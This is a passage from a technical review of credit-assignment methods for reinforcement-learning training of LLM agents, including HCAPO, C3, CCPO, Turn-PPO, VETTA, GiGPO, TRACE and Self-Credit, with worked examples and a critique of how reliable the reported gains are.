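When a developer controls the randomness, two branches can share it. Suppose the unreliable tool either fails in both branches A and B or works in both. The average difference in reward is still 0.45, but the variance of the difference for a single pair of branches falls from 0.368 to 0.308 because some of the randomness cancels. Sharing can also increase the variance if an event that helps one branch hurts the other.

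Zhang points out that sharing changes only the variance as long as each branch, on its own, still faces the intended randomness. Making the tool work every time would break this condition and raise A's measured advantage back to 0.30, the correct value for a tool that never fails.

Sharing the model's random seed is probably less useful. Once two branches contain different text, the same random number can select unrelated tokens.

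### When a log can't reveal the effect of a decision

Zhang's first proposition gives three conditions for measuring the credit contrast $\Delta(a)$ defined earlier by restarting. The software must restore the full state $z$, both actions must be possible there, and both branches must follow the same rules $\rho$ for continuing and scoring. The average difference in reward between the branches is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. In the unreliable tool example, 100 independent pairs of branches would estimate the difference of 0.45 between A and B with a standard error of about 0.06.

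The second proposition shows that, without restoration or further assumptions, a log of text, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which we can picture as two versions of a server. Half the servers are old and half are new, but the log doesn't record which. The agent always uses the old command on old servers and the new command on new ones, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

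| Server | Command in the log | Reward | Other command, world 1 | Other command, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New | New | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, the new command works on every server and the old one works on half, so choosing the new command raises the average reward by 0.5. In world 2, the roles are reversed, so choosing the new command lowers the average reward by 0.5. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data can distinguish them.

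This result has limited relevance to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent in the example must know something that the log leaves out for its choice to always match the server. A model in training samples its choice based only on the text it sees. If the log contains all of that text, the choice can't depend on the hidden version except through the text. The average reward after each command then shows that command's average effect, provided the model sometimes tries both. REINFORCE therefore still gives the right gradient on average when part of the state is hidden. The result matters more for logs from people or other systems that had access to more information.

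### Looking back from a success

Zhang's survey groups three 2026 methods, HCAPO, C3 and CCPO, as ways of reasoning backwards from a finished trajectory. It describes C3's alternative outcomes as approximated by a language model, but the papers that introduced C3 and CCPO describe real reruns. Of the three, only HCAPO assigns credit without generating a new continuation.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, developed HCAPO from the hindsight formula described earlier, which compares how likely an action looks before and after the outcome is known. HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and computes how likely the model would now be to write each action in the log. For an action with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the score is

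$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{temp}}\,m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid y_{<j},s_t,s_{\text{final}})\right)$$

where $s_{\text{final}}$ is the successful outcome and the constant $T_{\text{temp}}$ controls how sharply scores differ. HCAPO divides each score by the average score in the trajectory, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the trajectory's reward. After normalising the result across the group, it adds it to the usual GRPO advantage, ignoring negative corrections in successful trajectories.

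The division is the weak point, because hindsight credit should compare an action's hindsight probability with its ordinary probability in the same situation, whereas HCAPO compares it with the scores of other actions. Suppose a successful trajectory has two actions. Action A has a probability of 0.5 ordinarily and 0.8 given success, and a routine step has a probability of 0.95 in both cases. The correct ratios are 1.6 for A and 1 for the routine step. HCAPO divides both scores by their average of 0.875, which gives 0.91 for A and 1.09 for the routine step, reversing their order. *GraphHCA* (2026), a later paper on hindsight credit for agents, also identifies the hindsight probability as hard to estimate.

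HCAPO nevertheless improved on GRPO in tests with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | ALFWorld, household tasks | WebShop, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO, which groups similar states | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |

The method's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the GRPO, PPO and GiGPO scores come from earlier papers. Computing the hindsight scores took 8.3% of training time. WebShop trajectories were also shorter, at about 5.8 steps compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may judge their actions poorly, and that adding the outcome to the prompt creates text unlike what the model normally sees.

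HCAPO doesn't solve the problem of the unreliable tool. If the model's work is right but the tool fails, the reward is 0, so multiplying it by a hindsight ratio gives 0. The GRPO part of the advantage still penalises every action.

A more basic objection is that the model predicts what would have happened instead of measuring it. An action can look important in a successful run even if every alternative would also have worked, and experiments by Du and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell from the text alone whether an action mattered.

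Gonuguntla tested a different kind of guess, using logs to predict what would happen if another model took over partway through a task. The prediction for each switch was the result of the new model's own complete run on the same task. All three switches that succeeded had been predicted to fail, and the two that had been predicted to succeed failed. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and this method didn't ask a model to reason about the change, but the errors show that a plausible substitute for a rerun can fail in the cases that matter.

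### Rerunning a team of agents

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) can rerun decisions exactly because its agents communicate only through recorded text. Its method, C3, returns to the point before one agent's message and samples $n$ alternative messages from the current model. For each alternative, the rest of the team finishes the task $c$ times. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

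Chen and colleagues also derive how noisy this credit is. If the reward after a given message has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With four alternatives, four continuations of each and $\sigma^2=0.16$, the standard error is about 0.23. Sixteen continuations of each would halve it. In teams with 2 to 10 decision points, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance. An unreliable judge adds variance to $\sigma^2$, which increases the number of continuations needed.

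The researchers checked the rankings against a separate reference based on 16 continuations per message. C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29. These figures come from a two-agent team, where the opening message mattered a lot. In a ten-agent chain, the opening message had so little effect that rankings of the alternatives from two halves of the same data were almost unrelated.

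Training with C3 also gave better results. A two-agent team based on Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same credit and 69.3% for a method that used a critic. Because answers were limited to 512 tokens, part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that text-only mathematics avoids the difficulties of tools and websites. They separate variables that the system records and restores, random events that it can resample, and hidden state, for which it can do neither. Resampling a random event adds noise but no bias, while hidden state removes the guarantee of no bias.

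CCPO, from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, removes a message instead of replacing it. One agent, the Thinker, writes some reasoning, and another, the Solver, uses it to answer. The Solver also answers without the reasoning, and the Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta=R_{\text{together}}-R_{\text{alone}}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the Thinker gets +1 if its message turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. The reward for the Solver's answer without the message doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it adds no bias to the Thinker's gradient. But this credit compares the message with no message, while the advantage compares it with the Thinker's usual messages. Chen and colleagues show that the difference shifts the credit of every possible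 message at that point by the same amount. The messages keep the same ranking, but comparing credit between agents can be misleading.

With GRPO, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than shared credit on MATH500 across four models. On AMC23, a small competition set, its results ranged from 12.5 points worse to 15 points better. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once and didn't match compute, so these results are weak evidence for the method.

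### A sensible search that finds nothing

Suppose an agent can search an archive before it answers a question. The archive contains the right document half the time, and the agent can't tell in advance whether it does. The agent answers correctly 90% of the time with the document and 30% of the time without it. Searching therefore gives it a 60% chance of success, compared with a 30% chance of success if it skips the search. If the agent searches half the time, its starting value is 0.45 and searching has an advantage of +0.15.

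A search that finds nothing was just as good a decision, but different ways of assigning credit treat it differently:

| Credit for searching | Finds the document | Finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage, given what the agent knew | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Change in value over the whole turn | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| Advantage, given what the archive contains | +0.30 | 0 |

All three average +0.15, so each teaches the agent to search if training includes enough archives of both kinds. The second penalizes every search that finds nothing because it combines the decision with the environment's response.

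GRPO gives the third row on average, because every attempt in a group usually starts with the same archive. Restarting from a snapshot does too, since it restores the archive. More attempts at the same task therefore won't show that searching an empty archive was sensible, and only tasks with other archives can. If training repeats a small set of tasks, the agent may memorise which archives are worth searching.

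Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from sensible attempts to learn more and from missing information that no available action could supply. Most credit methods don't make this distinction explicitly. TRACE partly does so by measuring how much each tool call raises the probability that a fixed model gives the correct answer. A search that adds no evidence gets about zero credit, while a useful search gets positive credit even if the agent later answers wrongly.

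A search can also help by ruling out a place to look, even if it doesn't make the answer easier to guess. TRACE partly accounts for such delayed benefits by averaging a turn's credit with the progress made over the next few turns. If the agent then finds the document elsewhere, the empty search shares the credit, but so does any useless action taken just before the document was found.

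## Assigning credit to turns in agent training

An agent's environment reacts only when the model finishes a turn. A shell runs a complete command and a search engine answers a complete query, so a turn is the smallest piece of output that can change anything outside the transcript. Treating each turn as a decision, instead of each token, also leaves far fewer decisions. The software-repair agents in the FC-SWE study wrote nearly 300 tokens per turn.

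### Which turn, and which tokens within it

Let $H_k$ be the transcript before turn $k$, and let the model's response $a_k$ consist of the tokens $y_{k,1},\dots,y_{k,L_k}$. The environment does nothing while the model writes, so the response's advantage is the sum of its tokens' advantages:

$$A(H_k,a_k)=\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}A(s_{k,j},\,y_{k,j})$$

where $s_{k,j}$ is the text before token $j$. Suppose a response reasons its way to the right file, which is worth +0.2, and then mistypes the path, which costs 0.3. The turn's advantage is −0.1. A method that credits whole turns gives −0.1 to every token, including the good reasoning. This is uniform credit on a smaller scale, so it is still right on average, and it is less noisy because it leaves out what happened in other turns. A second level of credit would separate the reasoning from the typing error.

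Text from the environment should get no credit, because the model didn't write it. But training software computes a probability for every token in the transcript, including those in a 5,000-token test log, so it has to multiply the environment tokens' contribution to the loss by zero. This is called masking. Without it, a successful attempt would train the model to write the web pages and error messages that came before the success. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes masking as the usual way to extend single-response training to many turns.

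A token-level critic also has to skip the environment's text, going directly from the last token of one response to the first token of the next. The change in value between those two tokens includes how much better or worse the environment's reply was than expected. At $\lambda=0$, the last token of a turn, which may be only a closing bracket, gets all the credit or blame for that reply.

### The collapse in RAGEN

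Interest in turn-level credit grew partly out of a failure that *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models with both GRPO and PPO on four tasks: a single choice between two gambles (Bandit), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery grid (Frozen Lake), and the shopping simulation WebShop. Each update used 16 attempts from each of 8 starting states, and each attempt could last up to five turns.

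On Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose and then collapsed. On Bandit, the model reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". Before a collapse, the rewards for different attempts usually became more alike. On Frozen Lake with PPO, their spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

These experiments give little evidence that uniform credit caused the collapse. Training collapsed even on Bandit, where credit can't go to the wrong turn because there is only one. PPO's critic only delayed the collapse on Bandit and Sokoban, and on Frozen Lake GRPO was more stable than PPO. The main remedy was to train only on the starting states whose attempts had the most varied rewards, which doesn't change how credit is assigned within an attempt. Keeping half of the starting states was enough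 to prevent the collapse with PPO on Frozen Lake.

Another RAGEN result does suggest a credit assignment problem, this time within a turn. On Sokoban, the model's reasoning shrank from 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 training steps, and a version trained without reasoning did about as well. The researchers also found incoherent reasoning in attempts that earned high rewards. An outcome reward gives the same credit to a move and the reasoning before it, so a lucky move reinforces that reasoning even if it is incoherent.

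In *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), most of the same group reassessed the failure. They had previously treated a drop in entropy as a warning sign, but found that a model can keep writing varied text that no longer depends on the prompt. To detect this "template collapse", they compute how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning fits its own prompt no better than 63 others, picking the best-fitting prompt is right only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, a related measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14.

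*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to prompts whose attempts all earn nearly the same reward. The advantages for such a prompt are close to zero, but the KL penalty and the bonus for varied output keep changing the model regardless of the prompt. Dropping these prompts raised peak success by an average of 6.9 points across four tasks with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO, although GRPO did 3 points worse on Frozen Lake. The benefit disappeared when the researchers made Frozen Lake's moves almost entirely random, presumably because the rewards then varied mostly through luck. Both papers therefore find too few informative differences between attempts, and assigning credit more finely within each attempt wouldn't necessarily fix that.

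### Critics that value whole turns

ArCHer, from 2024, trains a critic on whole turns and uses its estimates to guide an ordinary token-by-token policy gradient. Turn-PPO adapts PPO to the same idea. Its critic estimates the value once per turn, after reading the environment's latest reply, and the advantage of turn $k$ is

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(H_{k+1})-V(H_k),\qquad \hat A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}$$

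where $r_k$ is any reward that arrives in that turn and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward for each turn of delay. Every token in the response gets $\hat A_k$. The method assumes that a critic can judge from the transcript how the rest of the task will go.

Counting in turns makes $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ easier to set. Li and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.99$, at which a reward ten turns away keeps about a third of its direct weight. Per token, the same settings would erase distant rewards, so they kept both at 1 for token-level PPO. The table shows average rewards from their experiments:

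| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The researchers tried to stop GRPO from crashing by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more varied prompts. The more varied prompts delayed the crash, and the other two changes barely helped. The researchers attribute the crashes to uniform credit across turns and noisy advantage estimates, but no experiment in the paper separates the two. Token-level PPO didn't crash either, so the turn critic isn't what prevented the crashes.

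Turn-PPO changes how PPO clips updates as well as how it assigns credit. It multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response and clips the product. If each of 300 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.35, which is past the usual limit of 1.2, while token-level PPO wouldn't clip any of them. Turn-PPO clipped far more often in practice, and the researchers think this contributes to its stability. We therefore can't attribute all of its lead over token-level PPO to better credit assignment.

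Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate credit at both levels. One small critic has two outputs, one for the value before each turn and one for the value before each token, and the two resulting advantages combine as

$$\hat A_{k,j}=\hat A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(\hat A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}\hat A_{k,i}^{\text{tok}}\right)$$

The bracket averages to zero over a response, so the turn advantage sets the overall level and the token part only moves credit around within it. The researchers trained all the methods in this table themselves, and it gives the percentage of tasks each one solved:

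| Method | Sokoban, reward only at the end | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld, simulated experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Switching from token-level to turn-level values makes a much larger difference than the further switch to VETTA. The switch to VETTA also changes the critic, which keeps only the first two layers of the pretrained network, while the critics in the PPO baselines keep all 28 or 36. In separate tests of VETTA, two layers worked better than 28 and cut the critic's computing time by about 90%.

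With the settings VETTA uses ($\gamma=\lambda=1$ for tokens), its token-level adjustment doesn't single out the tokens that change the critic's estimate. A token's advantage is the reward still to come minus the critic's estimate before that token. The reward still to come is the same for every token in a response, so subtracting the response's average advantage cancels it and leaves only the critic's average estimate minus its estimate before the token. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 halfway through a response. Every token in the first half gets +0.1, including the one that caused the rise, and every token in the second half gets −0.1.

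In a test on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the combined credit solved 72.8% of tasks, against 67.4% for token credit alone and 59.8% for turn credit alone. But when Chen and colleagues also trained the critic on only the level in use, turn credit rose to 68.0% and token credit fell to 44.8%. Because the results depend so much on how the critic is trained, the combined credit's lead of about 5 points is hard to interpret. The paper's error bars come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

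### A critic that sees the answer

During training, the software often knows things that the agent doesn't, such as the reference solution or the tests that will grade the work. SWEET-RL, a 2025 method, shows the reference answer to the critic. Writing $c$ for this extra information, the advantage becomes

$$A(H_k,a_k,c)=Q(H_k,a_k,c)-V(H_k,c)$$

The agent chose $a_k$ without seeing $c$, so $V(H_k,c)$ is the same for every possible action and works as a baseline. The gradient stays unbiased as long as $c$ was fixed before the agent acted. The critic's task is also easier, because it can compare a half-finished program with a working one instead of solving the problem itself.

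A well-informed critic can still assign surprising credit in individual attempts. In the earlier archive example, a critic that had the information that the archive was empty would give a sensible search no credit. Wei and colleagues gave their terminal critics access to the grading tests but didn't report results for the same critics without them, so the effect of the extra information is unknown.

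### Comparing actions taken from the same state

An agent that attempts a task several times often comes back to the same web page or room. GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, uses these repeats in place of a critic:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting state, and each attempt gets its usual GRPO advantage, $A^E$.
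2. The software finds every environment state that occurs more than once, in different attempts or within one.
3. For each visit to such a state, it computes the discounted reward that followed, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$.
4. The action's step advantage compares that figure with the average over all visits to the state:

$$A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{F}$$

5. The tokens of the action get $A^E+\omega A^S$, where $\omega$ is a chosen weight.

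$F$ is either the standard deviation or 1. None of this requires extra attempts, and Feng and colleagues report that it adds less than 0.002% to training time.

Suppose an agent shops for the same product four times, and a search takes it to the same results page each time. In attempt 1, it clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In attempt 2, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. In attempt 3, it clicks the right item and buys it. In attempt 4, it clicks the right item but then chooses the wrong size and fails. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $F=\omega=1$, the five visits to the results page get the following credit:

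| Attempt and action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage | Total with $A^E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wrong item | 0.86 | +0.31 | +0.81 |
| 1, right item, after going back | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| 2, next page | 0 | −0.55 | −1.05 |
| 3, right item | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| 4, right item | 0 | −0.55 | −1.05 |

GiGPO gives the two clicks in attempt 1 different credit, whereas GRPO would give them the same. But the wrong click gets less only because it came two turns further from the reward, which is therefore discounted more. The right click in attempt 4 gets the same penalty as moving to the next page, because GiGPO judges each action by what followed it in its own attempt.

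RTMC, a related method from 2026, estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$ as the average reward after action $a$ in state $s$ and uses $\hat Q(s,a)-\hat V(s)$ as the credit, so identical actions in the same state get the same credit. Each of the three clicks on the right item then gets (0.95 + 0.95 + 0)/3 − 0.55 = +0.08. These credits add up to +0.25, as do GiGPO's separate credits of +0.40, +0.40 and −0.55. Because the totals match, *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that the two methods are essentially equivalent. They differ, however, if the model wrote different reasoning before each click, because GiGPO then penalises only the reasoning from the failed attempt. Under RTMC, the click on the wrong item still gets +0.31, more than a click on the right item, because the agent tried it only once and happened to recover.

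With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO by 12.6 points on ALFWorld and 9.1 on WebShop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led by 13.3 and 10.6 points.

When a state occurs only once, the reward that followed equals the average, so the step advantage is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. If the state were the whole transcript, this would happen almost everywhere, since two attempts rarely contain the same text beyond the first turn or so. GiGPO therefore matches the environment's state and ignores how the agent got there. This assumes that the agent's path doesn't affect its chance of success in a given task. But in attempt 1, the agent already knew that one item was wrong when it saw the results page a second time, so its chance of success had probably changed even though the page hadn't.

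GiGPO is poorly suited to searching the open web and editing large programs, because queries vary in wording and each edit produces a new set of files. When Tao and colleagues tested it on research questions, it averaged 26.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 29.7% with a 30-billion-parameter one, against 29.5% and 32.5% for GRPO. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.9 points with Qwen3-32B but trailed it by 1.6 with Qwen3-8B. With a Gemma model on GAIA, a set of research tasks, GiGPO scored 13.3% against GRPO's 34.3%.

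GiGPO did worse than GRPO, which wouldn't happen if it merely reduced to GRPO, so the matches it does find must sometimes assign credit wrongly. Discounting may be part of the problem. If two successful visits in a group have discounted returns of 0.86 and 0.95, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small difference into −0.7 and +0.7, which strongly favours the shorter route. BrowseComp-Plus questions reward a longer search, but the GiGPO agents stopped sooner, after 6.7 turns instead of 10.8 with the smaller model.

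Researchers have found several ways to get more matches. *OpCredit* (2026) reports that RTMC reduces each state and action to a compact signature, so that situations with different wording can count as the same. It also reports that GraphGPO credits an action for moving closer to states from which other attempts succeeded. *RTPO* (2026) creates matches by starting several continuations from the same turn, which requires an environment that can restart.

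### Progress towards a known answer

If the right answer is short and known during training, the software can check after each turn whether the answer has become easier to guess. IGPO rewards each turn with the change in the probability of the right answer. TRACE uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure that probability, so the measure stays the same as the policy changes. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ turns. Tao and colleagues define the remaining gap as $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps it above zero, and the credit for the next turn is

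$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose a search halves the gap from 4 to 2, a second search changes nothing, and opening a misleading page widens the gap to 2.5. The three turns get credits of +0.69, 0 and −0.22. These add up to log(4/2.5) = 0.47, which depends only on the starting and final gaps, so the agent can't get extra credit by padding the transcript with searches. The logarithm gives equal credit for halving a large gap and halving a small one.

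In practice, TRACE averages this credit over three turns to account for delayed benefits, so the credits no longer sum exactly. It then adds a share of the final outcome to the credit for the last few turns, multiplies each turn's total by 0.2, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

Using the same model, data and tools as GRPO, TRACE raised the average score on four research benchmarks from 29.5% to 34.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5% to 38.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus with the smaller model, GRPO scored 30.0%, adding the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4%, and using the log-ratio gave 35.5%. Averaging over too many later turns lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's. Each of these variants was trained only once.

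The method assumes that a transcript that makes the answer easy for one model to predict also makes the policy likely to succeed. This assumption is reasonable when the answer is a name or a date. But a software patch can take many correct forms, so the probability of one reference patch is weak evidence of whether the agent's own approach will work. Tao and colleagues limit their claims to short answers. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no reference answer. A fixed model reads the log and estimates the probability that each step made progress, and the training algorithm adds a credit based on these estimates to the outcome advantage. This approach depends on the fixed model's estimates being accurate and carries the same risk of exploitation as a process reward model.

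### Letting the agent cite its own turns

Self-Credit uses the agent's own citations to identify which turns mattered. When the transcript gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. It cites turns again at the end of the attempt. An agent rewarded for citations could cite every turn, so the method checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. To compare attempts, it treats two searches as the same turn if they retrieved largely the same documents.

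Each cited turn's advantage is the attempt's GRPO advantage multiplied by a weight:

| Outcome of this attempt | Attempts that cite a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least two successes and no failures | $w_s$, the largest for a success |
| Success | Both successes and failures | 1 |
| Success | This one only | $\beta$, between 1 and $w_s$ |
| Failure | At least two failures and no successes | $w_f$, at least 1 |
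| Failure | Any other combination | 1 |

Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1. The weights are never negative, so a useful search in a failed attempt still gets a penalty, and if every attempt fails, every advantage stays at zero. TRACE can reward progress in both cases. Self-Credit, however, needs no reference answer beyond what the final check uses, but its rules assume that turns contribute to the outcome independently, which is doubtful when one search supplies the name for the next.

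The fairest baseline is SUPO, which also trains the agent to summarise but gives uniform credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0% and SUPO 36.9% with Qwen3-32B, and 40.6% and 32.1% respectively with Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds. The test set has only 83 questions, so a 10-point difference is about eight questions.

Removing the extra penalty for repeated failures lowered the scores to 34.9% and 26.5%, both below SUPO. The smaller model then searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Citing random turns gave 38.6% and 32.5%, slightly above SUPO. The choice of turns seems to matter, but only in combination with the penalties.

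### Credit across summaries

Summaries also break the trajectory into pieces. After each one, the model continues from the question and the summary alone, so a long attempt becomes several separate texts for training. The software has to compute each token's probability from the context the model had when it wrote that token, which excludes any history already deleted. It also has to count each attempt once in the group baseline, however many pieces the attempt has. Otherwise, attempts with more summaries would weigh more in the average.

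SUPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in every piece, including the summaries. This is still right on average, but a summary is an especially important decision because everything after it depends on what it kept. If an agent has a 60% chance of success and its summary leaves out a crucial date, lowering the chance to 20%, the summary's advantage is −0.4. When the attempt fails, uniform credit penalizes the summary, the good searches before it and the searches after it that were unlikely to succeed, all equally. Self-Credit doesn't compare summaries across attempts either. It automatically treats them as cited when an attempt succeeds, so a poor summary gets extra credit if the agent succeeds despite it.

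Branching can measure the effect of a summary directly. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) describes a system in which one agent records facts, a second summarises them and a third answers questions. During training, the system samples several sets of facts, several summaries of each set, and several answers from each summary. A summary's credit comes from the average reward of the answers that used it, and a set of facts gets its credit from the average over all its summaries. With four samples at each stage, one question requires 4 sets of facts, 16 summaries and 64 answers. An agent that summarises ten times during a long task couldn't branch this way at every summary, because the number of samples would quadruple each time.

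### Credit across sub-agents

An orchestrator is a model that divides a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. If the task fails, the plan may have been bad or a sub-agent may have done its part badly, and a single shared reward doesn't indicate which.

For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. The sub-agents' reports then count as replies from the environment, so the software masks them, and only the orchestrator's decisions need credit. Keeping the sub-agents fixed also makes that credit more consistent, because a good way to delegate a task doesn't become a bad one when a sub-agent changes during training. The sub-agents' random mistakes still affect the orchestrator, as an unreliable tool's would. The orchestrator also learns to divide work in a way that suits these particular sub-agents and might not suit better ones.

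*MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains both sides and separates their credit by repetition. For each question, a designer model proposes several teams of agents, and each team attempts the question several times. The designer's reward for a team is the average result of that team's attempts:

$$r(d_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(e_{i,j})$$

where $d_i$ is a design and $e_{i,1},\dots,e_{i,N}$ are its attempts. If a design succeeds half the time, the average of four attempts has a standard error of 0.25, so small differences between designs remain hard to detect. The agents that carry out the work get the result of their own attempt, compared with all attempts at the question under every design. An attempt under a poor design therefore starts at a disadvantage. That adds noise but no bias, because those agents didn't choose the design.

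*SCAD* (2026) avoids the repeated executions by comparing orchestrators' decisions across finished attempts, much as GiGPO compares clicks. Subtask descriptions are short, and SCAD groups those with similar meanings, so histories made up of them repeat more often than full transcripts would. It also gives credit to the decision to stop delegating and answer. When few attempts share a history, SCAD moves the estimate towards the average for the whole problem, which limits the effect of one lucky attempt on the credit for a plan.

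## Whether finer credit improves training

Many turn-level methods beat GRPO in their own papers, yet GRPO is still the usual choice for training agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training".

The argument for finer credit has three parts: uniform credit gets noisier as tasks get longer, better estimates of each decision's credit remove much of that noise, and the improvement is worth the extra computation and any bias in the estimates.

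Tao and colleagues argue that outcome rewards become high-variance over tens or hundreds of tool calls. Measurements by Wei and colleagues support this for simulated control tasks, where noise grew roughly in proportion to length. But training can progress despite the noise. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to repair software in attempts of up to 300 turns. A modified GRPO that still assigned credit uniformly raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 27.0%.

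The second claim depends on how accurate the estimates are. Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, makes one attempt per task and uses a critic to estimate advantages, updating the critic twice per policy update. With one critic update instead, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set.

A finer unit of credit may not help either. Turn-PPO and VETTA did better with turn-level values than with token-level PPO, but SAO did worse with them. After 400 training steps, its token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two turn-level versions scored 87.3% and 85.8%.

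The turn-level versions of SAO, however, have a flaw in how they compute a turn's advantage. They subtract the critic's value estimate, which is based on the turn's own tokens (in one version, only the last token). Because this estimate already reflects what the model did, an accurate critic would give a higher estimate after a good turn, and subtracting it would cancel the credit the turn deserves. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against turn-level credit.

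### How reliable the published gains are

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with a method that credits whole trajectories | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| The extra computing cost, as a number | 21 |
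| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

93% of the papers isolate the effect of their method, but only 45% fully match budgets. Repeated training runs are reported in 1 of the 15 reasoning papers and 9 of the 27 others. The 42 papers aren't a random sample of the field. Zhang's counts describe what the papers report, not whether their results are correct.

The lack of repeated runs matters because many of the reported gains are only a few points. Suppose scores vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries five variants with no real effect and compares the best one with a single baseline run will find an average gain of 2.3 points.

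Gains can also shrink or disappear with newer models. GiGPO's large leads over GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop were measured on older models. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026) retested GiGPO with Qwen3.5-4B in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. GiGPO led by 3.2 points on ALFWorld, where GRPO already solved 93.8% of tasks, and trailed by 4.8 points on WebShop.

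Zhang notes that researchers have tested current methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns, although some 2026 studies go further. Results at that length don't predict results at 100 turns. Longer trajectories add noise, which makes finer credit more valuable, but they also make it harder to estimate. Exact states repeat less often in open-ended tasks, critics have to process longer transcripts, and continuations take more compute.

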